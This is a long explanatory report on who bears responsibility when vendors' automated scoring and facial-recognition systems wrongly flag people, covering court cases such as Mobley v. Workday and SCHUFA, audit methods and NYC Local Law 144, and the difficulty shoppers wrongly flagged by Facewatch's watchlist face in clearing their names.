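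A vendor whose score counts as a decision may produce it only if the score is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human review, give their side and contest the result. The ruling left the German court to examine whether German law provided a valid basis for SCHUFA's scoring, and did not itself find the scoring unlawful.

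#### How strongly must the client rely on the score?

The court did not say how often a client must follow a score for the score to count as a decision. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another examines their income and refuses only 50. SCHUFA's score is very likely a decision about the first bank's applicants but may not be one about the second bank's, even though the same model produced it from the same data.

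The vendor's legal position depends partly on how its clients use its scores, which it may be unable to see. A vendor could ask clients how often they depart from its scores, but both companies have a reason to exaggerate the client's independence. If the client appears to weigh other evidence, the vendor can argue that its score was not a decision, and the client can argue that a person made the final one. A record of how often staff overrule the score would be better evidence of independence than a contract that allows them to.

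### Do the three answers conflict?

The cases differ in what the law required, who had set the criteria and what evidence the court had.

| | CoreLogic | Workday | SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Fair Housing Act | US laws on job discrimination | GDPR |
| Main question | Did the vendor directly cause the refusal? | Did employers delegate part of hiring to the vendor? | Did the lender draw strongly on the score? |
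| Who set the criteria | The landlord | The vendor's AI, according to the applicants | The vendor |
| Basis of the ruling | Evidence from a trial | Allegations the judge had to accept | Facts supplied by a German court |
| Result so far | Vendor not liable | Case continues | The score can be a decision |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the facts. CrimSAFE selected records using the landlord's criteria. Lin excludes from Mobley's group anyone screened only on an employer's own criteria, so CoreLogic might well have escaped liability under her approach too. The Second Circuit cleared CoreLogic partly because the company did not create the screening policies, so a vendor that scores tenants with its own model, under criteria the landlord cannot see, would have a weaker defence.

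Courts still disagree about vendors' liability for recommendations. Suppose a vendor's model rates an applicant "low" and a manager who is free to ignore the rating rejects the applicant. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, the manager's decision comes between the vendor and the harm, so the vendor is probably not liable. Under Lin's reasoning, the rating is part of the selection process, and the applicant has already been disadvantaged when the manager sees it. The Second Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in California, and the two cases concern different laws, so both approaches could remain in use for years.

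WinnResidential's statement about "trust" would matter more under the EU's test. If the company nearly always refused people whom CrimSAFE flagged, a court could find that it drew strongly on the result. The Second Circuit did not need to measure how often it did so. The comparison is imperfect, because the landlord had written the rule that CrimSAFE applied, and the GDPR has separate restrictions on handling criminal records.

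The cases also involve different remedies. Mobley wants compensation and an order to stop the alleged discrimination. Kistler and Bhaumik's suit against Eightfold would let applicants see and dispute their scores without any finding of discrimination. The SCHUFA ruling similarly concerns having a score explained and being able to challenge it, which a person may want even if the score is accurate.

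### A client that bought faulty technology: Rite Aid

A client may still be responsible even if the vendor is found responsible too. In December 2023, the FTC accused the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition recklessly in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The technology, which Rite Aid had bought from two vendors, compared shoppers with a database of people Rite Aid suspected of theft or other wrongdoing and alerted staff when it found a match.

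According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed shoppers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. One image in the database generated more than 900 alerts within five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. The person in the image could hardly have visited all of them, so anyone comparing alerts across shops should have noticed the problem.

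The FTC argued that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had added poor-quality images and had not trained staff properly. One vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty that the facial recognition was accurate. The disclaimer might have limited Rite Aid's claim against the vendor, but it did not excuse Rite Aid from checking the system's accuracy and, if anything, was a reason to check.

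Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to an order that banned it for five years from using facial recognition for security. The order also required it to delete the images and any models built from them. If it used other automated biometric systems, it had to test them, notify people it added to a database and respond to complaints. The order did not compensate the shoppers.

The case settled, so no court tested the FTC's arguments. It still shows that a regulator can pursue a client for how it chose, configured and used a vendor's product without first deciding whether the vendor built it badly. But an order against one client does not require the vendor to fix the same product for its other customers.

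Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has also barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). This rule keeps the employer responsible but does not itself make the vendor liable.

### Duties for both under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to the provider (usually the vendor) and the deployer (usually the client). The main duties apply to "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and detecting cheating in exams. The Act's list of these uses does not name private tenant screening, so a product like CrimSAFE might fall outside it.

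A provider must manage risks, document its data, give clients instructions that explain the system's accuracy and limits, and keep monitoring its performance after selling it. A deployer must follow those instructions, train the people who oversee the system, watch for problems and report serious ones to the provider. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

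A client takes on the provider's duties if it sells the system under its own name, changes it substantially or gives it a new high-risk purpose. For example, a shop that ranked job applicants with software built to count visitors would become the provider of a hiring system. Moving a threshold within the range the vendor planned for would probably not make the client a provider, even though it could change who gets flagged.

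People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the client, as the system's deployer, to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. This is simpler than finding the vendor, but the client can explain only what it knows. The SCHUFA ruling can help by letting the person also question the vendor about its score, although someone who uses both routes may have to deal with two companies.

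In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Once the duties apply, companies that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not give a flagged person a right to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

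### Indemnities and who finally pays

Vendor and client can also agree in advance who will pay for a claim by including an indemnity in their contract, which is a promise by one company to cover certain losses of the other. A vendor might promise to pay if its model discriminates, while the client promises to pay if it ignores the vendor's instructions. Chang thinks these clauses complement agency law well, because a court can hold the vendor responsible and the companies can then divide the cost as they agreed.

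An indemnity between the vendor and the client works best when both can negotiate. A national employer may be able to demand better terms, but a small landlord usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract. The indemnity changes which company pays in the end, but the flagged person is not a party to it and can still sue whichever company the law makes liable.

In 2010, the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit refused to let a property company pass on to its architect the full cost of violating federal rules on access for disabled people. The court reasoned that a company that could shift all its liability would have less reason to obey the law. Other courts might apply the same reasoning to a client that tries to pass the whole cost of discrimination to its vendor.

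When one error affects all of a vendor's clients, they may recover little of their losses from the vendor. Suppose a vendor has 200 clients that each pay $50,000 a year, and one fault in its model exposes every client to a $1 million claim. Contracts often cap a supplier's liability, for example at one year's fees. Each client would then recover $50,000 and bear the other $950,000. Without a cap, the vendor would owe $200 million, which is 20 years of its revenue, and would probably go bankrupt before paying.

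A vendor with $10 million in annual revenue could pay an occasional $1 million claim if faults affected one client at a time, but an indemnity from a shared vendor is least reliable when the same mistake affects every client. A client that relies on such an indemnity should ask how much insurance the vendor carries and whether the limit applies to each client or to all of them together.

The GDPR gives the injured person more protection than a private contract. If a vendor and client are both responsible for harm from the same unlawful use of personal data, the person can recover the full amount from either, and the company that pays can claim the other's share. The person still has to prove the breach and the harm, but doesn't have to work out how much of the harm each company caused.

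## Who can audit a shared vendor, and what should they measure?

A person who sues over a flag needs evidence, and each company involved holds only part of it. If ten employers use one vendor and all reject the same applicant, each employer has a record of only one rejection, which looks unremarkable. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could audit a whole hiring system even if every company cooperated, because the results depend on how several companies' components and settings interact.

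The vendor usually comes closest, because it may hold records of all ten rejections. But its clients pay it, and an audit that finds a fault could drive customers away and help flagged people sue. Published audits may not be enough either. Sarah Bana, who helped analyse the pymetrics records, told HR Dive that she had expected the company's algorithms to be "an example of best practice". The company had already published audits, but they pooled the results of all its clients.

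### How pooled results can hide harm

Suppose clients A and B each receive 1,000 applications from group X and 1,000 from group Y. Client A selects 30% of applicants from group X and 60% from group Y, while client B selects 90% from group X and 60% from group Y.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.50 |
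| Client B | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both clients | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

Both clients fail the four-fifths rule, A because of its results for group X and B because of its results for group Y, but the pooled figures show no disparity. An applicant from group X whom client A rejects is not helped by client B's high selection rate for that group.

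Pooling can also make a vendor look worse than it is. Suppose A selects 30% of both groups and B selects 90% of both, so neither client favours either group. If 1,500 of the 2,000 applicants from group X apply to A, and 1,500 of the 2,000 from group Y apply to B, the pooled selection rates are 45% and 75%. The vendor fails the test only because the groups applied to the two employers in different proportions.

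Smaller pools can also hide adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped the pymetrics positions by occupation, Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs were selected at 81% of the highest group's rate, just above the 80% threshold. Yet about one in six of those positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

An auditor who tests hundreds of positions separately will find some failures by chance. Of 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 failed at first, and 82 remained after a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the reported failures. An auditor could reasonably use the list of 136 to decide which positions to investigate, but the 82 are better evidence of how common the problem is. An auditor could also start with the busiest positions, since fewer than a quarter of the positions accounted for 80% of the applications affected.

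### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the world's first law to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

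The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that describes the score as one of several equally weighted factors can therefore conclude that it has nothing to publish.

All these duties fall on employers. As Sharma and Molamohammadi point out, a vendor can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part in an audit. A vendor that does take part may give an independent auditor data from several employers together. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example appears to merge all of this data, which would leave only the last row of the table for clients A and B. The city's rules also let an employer that has never used a tool rely entirely on other employers' data, so it could publish a reassuring audit that contains no information about its own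 applicants.

The rules otherwise give auditors a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they do not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. They also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so even a perfect audit would not have tested Derek Mobley's claim about age.

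#### Few audits and little enforcement

*Null Compliance* looked at 267 employers and found only 14 published audit reports and 12 notices to candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is hiding an audit, has decided that the law doesn't apply to it or uses no tool that the law covers.

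In most of the published audits, the tools passed the four-fifths test. The researchers suspected that employers were posting good results and withholding bad ones, since a bad audit could attract a discrimination suit. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that ignoring the law was less risky than complying. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general. They are also hard to interpret. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 audits that found missing demographic data and opaque methods.

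The risk of a penalty was small because the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the agency. Even if every call had gone through, the agency would have received few complaints, because applicants seldom know that a tool rejected them or whether anyone audited it.

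The agency had also examined material posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. According to DLA Piper, city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency kept incomplete records. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

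Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, the agency's commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. Stricter enforcement would produce more published audits, but many of them could still be pooled.

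### What an audit should measure

#### Errors at each client and for each group

Local Law 144 audits compare selection rates, which do not show how many judgments were wrong. To measure errors, somebody has to check the judgments against the facts about the people flagged. Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random subset of applicants past the screening stage and see how they fare.

Suppose a vendor does not recommend 1,000 of an employer's applicants, and the employer interviews 50 of them at random and finds 20 suitable. The best estimate is that 40% of the rejections were mistaken, but with such a small sample the true figure could be from about 26% to 54%. One employer would struggle to estimate the rate for each racial group, but an auditor who combined samples from 100 employers could do so and still report large clients separately.

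Shops and schools can't safely ignore a random share of alerts about violence or suicide. Their auditors could instead give human reviewers a random mix of flagged and unflagged cases without telling them which are which. The mix needs unflagged cases because auditors who review only alerts, as school officials did in Lawrence, can't learn what share of innocent people the system flags or which dangers it misses.

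#### Flags that follow the same person

An auditor should measure how often every client flags the same person and compare that with the rate expected if the clients judged independently, as Bommasani and colleagues did for pymetrics. The auditor should also report how many people received two flags, three flags and so on.

This comparison can't separate shared mistakes from real differences between people. An auditor can also take people whom one client has confirmed as false positives and measure what share of them a second client also flagged. In the ten-client example, this share ranged from 5% when errors were independent to 100% when they were fully shared. This measure requires only a modest number of confirmed mistakes.

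#### The effect of default settings

The auditor should record how many clients have never changed the vendor's threshold or categories. Comparing those clients with the rest is a weak test of the default's effect, because clients that adjust their settings probably differ in other ways. If the vendor keeps its scores, the auditor can instead apply other thresholds to the same people's scores. Suppose 180 of a vendor's 200 clients use its default of 0.50, and raising it to 0.55 would clear 40% of the people they flag. The vendor's choice of default would then affect more people than most clients' own decisions would. The auditor should also count how often clients' staff overrule a flag.

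#### Changes between versions

Vendors retrain models and adjust thresholds throughout the year, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that the rules don't specify whether such changes require a new audit. Equifax's coding error lasted 22 days, so an auditor who examined the scores from one randomly chosen day that year would have had about a 6% chance of picking an affected day.

A vendor can test a change by running a fixed set of cases through the old version and the new one before release. The number of changed results matters as well as the overall error rate. Suppose both versions wrongly flag 5,000 of 100,000 innocent people, but only 3,000 people are on both lists. The error rate is unchanged, but every client that uses the new version will now wrongly flag 2,000 people whom the old version cleared. This comparison would probably have caught the Equifax error, because the scores changed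 while the borrowers' data did not.

### Linking records without creating a blacklist

Auditors cannot count how many clients flagged a person unless they can recognise that person in each client's records. Pymetrics gave every applicant a unique ID, so Bommasani and colleagues could follow applicants from one employer to another. Auditors can't do this with the US government's annual reports on large employers' workforces, which contain only totals.

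The same identifier could be used to build a blacklist. A vendor could sell employers a count of each applicant's previous rejections, and one false flag would then lead to others. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics therefore gave them anonymised IDs, barred them from trying to identify anyone and required them to encrypt the data, log who used it and delete it afterwards.

Where a vendor stores each client's data separately, an auditor could use codes to link records about the same person. A program would generate each code from the person's email address and a secret key held by the auditor, so each person would have the same code at every client. If the codes were made from email addresses alone, anyone with a list of addresses could compute them and look people up. Using a new key for each audit would prevent the vendor from combining several audits into a permanent history.

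Even with codes, someone who knew which four firms a colleague had applied to in a particular week might recognise the colleague's record. Linking can also go wrong. A person with two email addresses will look like two people, which makes rejection by every firm appear rarer than it is. If privacy concerns prevent linking altogether, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use household surveys to monitor the length of job searches. The surveys might reveal that some people were being shut out, but tracing the cause to one vendor would be difficult.

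### Turnitin's stated false-positive rate

Turnitin, a vendor known for checking students' essays for plagiarism, added a detector for AI-written text in April 2023. It stated that the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of documents, counting only those in which it attributed more than 20% of the text to AI. Turnitin reported testing this on 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT's release. The method is sensible because almost any flag on such a paper must be false, but it gives one average for a large and varied group of writers.

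Vanderbilt University switched Turnitin's detector off in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before and calculated that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false flags. The university also complained that Turnitin had turned the feature on with less than a day's notice, had at first offered no way to disable it, and had not explained how it worked.

A university can count how many essays the detector flags, but it can't easily count the false positives, because there is often no record that settles the matter when a student denies using AI. As with Watcher's blocks, the share of flags that are justified also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose the detector flags 1% of honest essays and catches 85% of those written by AI. If 5% of essays are written by AI, about 18% of the flags will be false. If only 1% of essays are written by AI, more than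 half of the flags will be false.

A university could repeat Turnitin's test on old essays by its own students, but it would need a lot of them. In a sample of 300, a 1% error rate would produce three false flags on average and a 2% rate would produce six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testing particular groups would take even more essays. An average error rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for nine-tenths of students and 5.5% for the rest, who might be the ones writing in a second language. The university would also have to repeat the test whenever Turnitin updated the detector.

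Correlated errors are a further risk. If something about a student's style triggers the detector, it may flag that student's essays in several courses. A disciplinary panel could mistake the repeated flags for independent evidence, when they may all come from the same error.

### Access to the vendor's evidence

#### The discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday*

People suing a vendor can ask a court to order it to hand over evidence, a process called discovery. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on a request by the job applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* for the code, data and results from Workday's own bias tests, and for its customers' data on applicants.

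Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over the bias tests because they were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were meant to inform legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. The applicants argued that code written by data scientists is not a communication with a lawyer. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Beeler accepted that raw data are not privileged but held that a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse them can be.

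The applicants also pointed out that Workday had advertised its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the case did not waive the privilege. Workday had not argued in court that the tests showed its tools were unbiased, which would have risked waiving the privilege. Judge Rita Lin upheld the order in June and called it "well-reasoned". Workday can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from applicants who allege bias.

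Houston Harbaugh, which defends companies, calls the ruling a roadmap and advises clients to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators. This advice also suggests a remedy, because tests that the law requires a vendor to run and submit to a regulator would be much harder to keep secret.

The customers' data presented a different obstacle because, under Workday's standard contract, each customer owns the data it stores in the software. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) adds that the contract keeps customers' data separate and narrowly limits when Workday may disclose it. Beeler found that Workday did not control the data in the legal sense because Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Yet some of the customers the applicants had approached told them to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits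 On AI Bias Testing*. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work together on a solution.

The applicants can still demand data from individual employers, but more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to Bot Mutiny. Even learning which ones to ask was difficult, because in 2025 Workday objected to giving the applicants a list of all its customers, and Lin accepted that disclosing it could be prejudicial. HR Dive reported that a list of employers using the AI features would instead go to an outside administrator, who would check which applicants were eligible to join the case.

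Beeler ordered Workday to produce government filings about its own workforce, because the company uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. Those filings may show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but they cover only one employer. CDF Labor Law advises clients to negotiate for ownership of their scoring data and access to the vendor's bias tests before they sign a contract. If many clients did so, an auditor could assemble the missing data from those clients without relying on the vendor.

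#### The 2021 audit of pymetrics

A vendor can also invite auditors in. In 2021 Christo Wilson and other computer scientists at Northeastern University published *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a cooperative audit of pymetrics. They inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

Pymetrics funded the audit and employed four of the paper's eight authors, so critics objected that the other four were not independent of the company. The funding does not show that the finding was wrong, and working with Pymetrics gave the researchers access that outsiders would not have had. The audit's narrow scope is a bigger limitation, because a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on the vendor's training data and still produce a disparity among the people who later apply.

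The 2021 finding is therefore compatible with the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found in real applications. Seven models is also a small sample, given that the later dataset included 555. If 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, an auditor who checked real outcomes at seven positions picked at random would have had about a 46% chance of finding none of those affected.

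Bommasani and colleagues had more independence. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information before publication, but it could not edit or veto their findings. If the findings were negative, it had 30 days to start fixing the problems and have the paper describe those efforts. This is sensible because applicants benefit if repairs start early. But pymetrics could have ended the agreement with a month's notice, and the researchers are not allowed to share the data, so others cannot easily check their analysis.

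The researchers acknowledge that their paper may also make other vendors less willing to cooperate. A vendor that shares nothing avoids this kind of embarrassment. They therefore want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms with at least 45 million EU users.

#### Testing from outside

Researchers without inside access can test a system by sending it invented cases and observing the results. This works reasonably well for a hate-speech classifier that anyone can query. In hiring, they see only whether the employer calls back, and can't tell whether the vendor's score or a recruiter caused a rejection. When applicants are assessed through 16 online games, a convincing performance is also harder to invent than a résumé. Outsiders usually can't query a system that monitors school accounts or a company's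 AI agents.

A regulator with investigative powers could avoid many of these obstacles by demanding records from the vendor. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies explore this, because a vendor's database may be the only place where one applicant's results at many employers appear together. In the US, however, agencies that enforce discrimination law can investigate only differences linked to protected characteristics such as race, sex or age. If every client rejects an applicant because of an arbitrary quirk in the vendor's model, the case may fall outside these agencies' authority, even if an audit would easily find the quirk.

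## How can a flagged person get a mistake corrected everywhere?

An audit can show how many mistakes a vendor makes, but it does not clear anyone's name. A wrongly flagged person has to get through five steps to do that, and usually no single company controls all of them.

| Step | Who can usually perform it |
|---|---|
| Learn that there is a flag | The client, because it deals with the person |
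| Learn who made it | The client can name the vendor, but if clients share a record, only the vendor may know which client created it |
| See the evidence | Whichever company holds it, often the client for video and the vendor for a score |
| Get a decision from someone able to change the flag | The client for its own ban, the vendor for a shared record or model |
| Have the correction reach every client | The vendor |

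A failure at any step stops the process. If 80% of wrongly flagged people got through each step, only about a third would get through all five.

### How Facewatch's watchlist works

Facewatch is a British vendor that shares a facial-recognition watchlist among shops. More than 125 retailers use it, including B&M, Sports Direct and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, according to Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026). In July 2026 Sainsbury's had the system in just over 55 shops and planned to have it in up to 200 by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026).

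Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy* explains that a listing starts when a shop uploads an incident report with a witness statement, which Facewatch reviews for reasonable grounds to suspect the person. Facewatch doesn't require a conviction or even a charge. It keeps most people on the list for up to 12 months after their last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon, an assault or a threat of either. It removes an incident if a court finds the person not guilty or the case is dropped, but that doesn't help people who are never charged.

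A camera at the shop then photographs everyone who enters, and Facewatch's software compares their faces with the list. If it finds a possible match, a second algorithm checks it. Facewatch sends an alert if the two faces are at least 99% similar or one of its analysts thinks they match. Elsewhere, the same notice says that a trained employee checks every alert, so it is unclear whether anyone at Facewatch looks at the strongest matches before the alerts go out. Shop staff compare the alert with the person in front of them and decide how to respond.

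Shops do not keep copies of the whole watchlist. Facewatch decides which shops receive alerts about each person, and tells retailers that this means "they don't have to worry about the responsibility of taking the sharing decision". Biometric Update reported that in 2022 Facewatch shared a listing with shops up to 8 miles away in London and up to 46 miles away in the countryside. Facewatch describes itself as the controller of the watchlist and each shop as a controller of the data it enters and uses. Both therefore have legal duties to the person on the list.

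The arrangement makes it hard for a flagged person to learn who flagged them. An alert includes pictures, the type of offence and any warnings, but a shop can open the full report only if it uploaded the report itself. If shop A lists someone and shop B turns them away, staff at shop B may not know who made the accusation, and Facewatch, which does know, is not there to ask.

### What 99.98% accuracy leaves out

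Facewatch sent 516,739 alerts in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, according to Retail Gazette's *Shop facial recognition cameras triggered record repeat offender alerts* (2026). Security Matters reported that it sent 57,111 in June 2026, its busiest month up to then.

Facewatch says its system is 99.98% accurate at recognising offenders, according to Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error*. The meaning of this figure depends on what it is a percentage of. If 0.02% of alerts involve the wrong face, June's alerts included about 11 false matches. If the system instead wrongly matches 0.02% of the innocent people it scans, it produces 2,000 false matches per 10 million of them.

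On either reading, the figure measures only matching errors, in which the software confuses two faces. It excludes staff errors, in which the software correctly recognises a listed person but employees approach somebody else, and wrongful listings, in which the software correctly recognises someone who should never have been on the list. Shops could therefore still remove innocent people even if the software made no matching errors.

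Sainsbury's cites a different measure of success, saying that 90% of the people the system identifies do not return. This does not show that the system identified the right people, because a wrongly accused shopper may also stay away.

### Shoppers who tried to clear their names

#### Staff approached the wrong person

Warren Rajah had shopped for a decade at the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London. Employees escorted him out, telling him that the facial-recognition system had flagged him. When he asked why, they pointed him to a poster in the window and told him to contact Facewatch, according to Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*.

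Rajah sent Facewatch, a company he had no dealings with, a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport. Facewatch replied that he was not on its database, so it had no record to correct. Staff had confused him with another customer, and Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender*.

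Sainsbury's had not solved the problem by the autumn. On 24 October 2026, two employees at its Canada Water shop told Oleh Sinkevych to leave and refused to explain why. On 7 November, guards escorted Monia Indge, a former teacher with terminal cancer, out of the Bromley branch, and Sainsbury's banned her from its shops nationwide. A poster with a QR code led her to Facewatch's website, and she spent several days seeking answers from both companies. Sainsbury's took ten days to apologise and acknowledge human error.

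Facewatch replied that its system had correctly flagged the people it was looking for in both cases, but that the human check had failed. It added that "we share responsibility for making sure it works every time". The posters sent shoppers to Facewatch, even though it had not made the mistake. Only Sainsbury's could say which employee had confused two people or lift its ban.

Sinkevych thinks the software leads staff to "switch off their own judgement". The cases are consistent with that but do not prove it, because shop staff also mistook customers for thieves before they had such software. International Business Times UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* (2026) reports that Sainsbury's suspended the system at one London shop in August after a wrong accusation.

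#### A shop listed an innocent man

Byron Long complained about the watchlist itself. On 29 April 2025, an employee of the discount chain B&M in Cardiff told Long in front of other customers that he was a thief and had to leave. The shop believed he had stolen £75 worth of goods on 9 April. He had in fact bought cat treats for £7, according to Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*.

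Video from the earlier visit showed Long paying. According to Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition*, staff told him the video was due to be deleted three days after they confronted him. The shop apparently kept its video for a little over three weeks, while a listing can last a year. If Long had next visited in the middle of May, the accusation would still have been in place, but the best evidence against it would have been deleted.

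B&M apologised, confirmed that his data had been removed from Facewatch and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. Facewatch replied that authorised users must confirm the accuracy of what they submit, and that it had suspended the user responsible. But its privacy notice says that Facewatch reviews every incident itself. A reviewer who reads only the witness statement cannot tell whether the theft it describes happened.

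This weakness also matters if an accuser lies. Big Brother Watch's *The Guardian* (2026) reports that a former guard at a shop that used Facewatch told The Guardian that shops had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons". Big Brother Watch, a civil-liberties group, says it was in contact with 21 wrongly flagged people over the preceding year. That number is a poor guide to how common mistakes are, because it includes only people who realised what had happened and found the group. It also covers all shops using the technology, not only Facewatch's clients.

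#### A flag of unknown origin

Many shoppers cannot tell what kind of mistake they are dealing with. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* reports that a woman was told to leave a Budgens shop for stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she had not been there for months. The software might have wrongly matched her to the thief, or an employee might have confused the two. A different company would have to fix each mistake, and she could not know which to ask until she had seen the evidence.

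Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition support* therefore advises people to send a subject access request to both the shop and the vendor. This is a legal demand for the data a company holds about them. Each request needs a photograph and proof of identity, which can be an obstacle, as Carmen Arroyo found when she requested her son's CrimSAFE file. The companies normally have a month to reply.

A month is much longer than the records last. Facewatch keeps alerts for seven days, or 48 hours according to another passage of its notice. It deletes them to protect privacy, and most shoppers would probably want it to. But if someone waits two weeks to complain, it may be impossible to tell whether the software or the staff made the mistake.

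### What the regulator found

In February 2022 the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), told Facewatch that its use of personal data failed to balance the interests of the company and its clients against people's rights. The ICO listed breaches of eight provisions, including those on lawfulness and fairness, data retention, biometric data, criminal-offence data and children.

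Facewatch sent more information and described changes it had made or would make. On 28 March 2023 the ICO (2023) closed the case without regulatory action. It accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose, recommended regular internal reviews and warned that it would return to the matter if it learned of further incidents. The changes Facewatch promised are blacked out in the published letter, so a flagged person cannot check whether the company made them. Biometric Update reports that an ICO official told The New York Times the changes included more signs, fewer alerts and sharing information about fewer offenders.

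Facewatch then announced that the ICO had found it "fully compliant" with data-protection law. The ICO responded publicly that it had not given the company blanket approval, and asked it to revise the statement and stop using the ICO's logo. Big Brother Watch (2023) says the findings vindicate its July 2022 complaint, although the ICO had reached them five months earlier. It also contrasts the outcome with that in Spain, where the regulator fined a supermarket chain about €2.5 million for using live facial recognition.

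By February 2026 the ICO was asking B&M and Facewatch about Long's case, more than nine months after the shop accused him. Sinkevych has since complained to the ICO too. It does not appear to have announced a decision on either case. The ICO can order a company to correct or erase data, but a fine alone would not correct anyone's record.

Facewatch says that people's rights concerning automated decisions do not apply to its service because humans are meaningfully involved. The ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* requires such involvement to be active and to have a real influence on the outcome. A guard who carefully compares the two faces meets that standard, but one who simply removes the nearest person when an alert arrives arguably does not. The flagged person has no easy way to find out whether the guard made a careful comparison.

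### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Shoppers in Britain have to ask for an explanation, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users one without being asked. If a platform has bought its moderation from a vendor, this duty falls on the platform, as the client. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must tell the user which rule it applied, the facts it relied on, whether it used automation and how to appeal.

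All but the smallest platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not use software alone to decide them. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator, at little or no cost. If the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. The platform must cooperate in good faith but is not bound by the body's decision.

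If similar rules had applied to Sainsbury's, the staff who removed Rajah would have had to give him a reason and tell him how to appeal to Sainsbury's. However, platforms have to send reasons only if they have the user's contact details, and a shop rarely knows a stranger's email address. The shop could instead hand the person a card with the time of the alert, a reference number and the shop's own complaints address.

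The Act is less useful for finding out who made a flag, because a platform must disclose that it used automation but doesn't have to name the vendor of its classifier. A successful appeal to one platform also doesn't bind any other. If five platforms remove a video because of one label in a shared database, the video's owner may have to appeal five times unless the platform that made the label corrects it.

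#### What reversal rates can show

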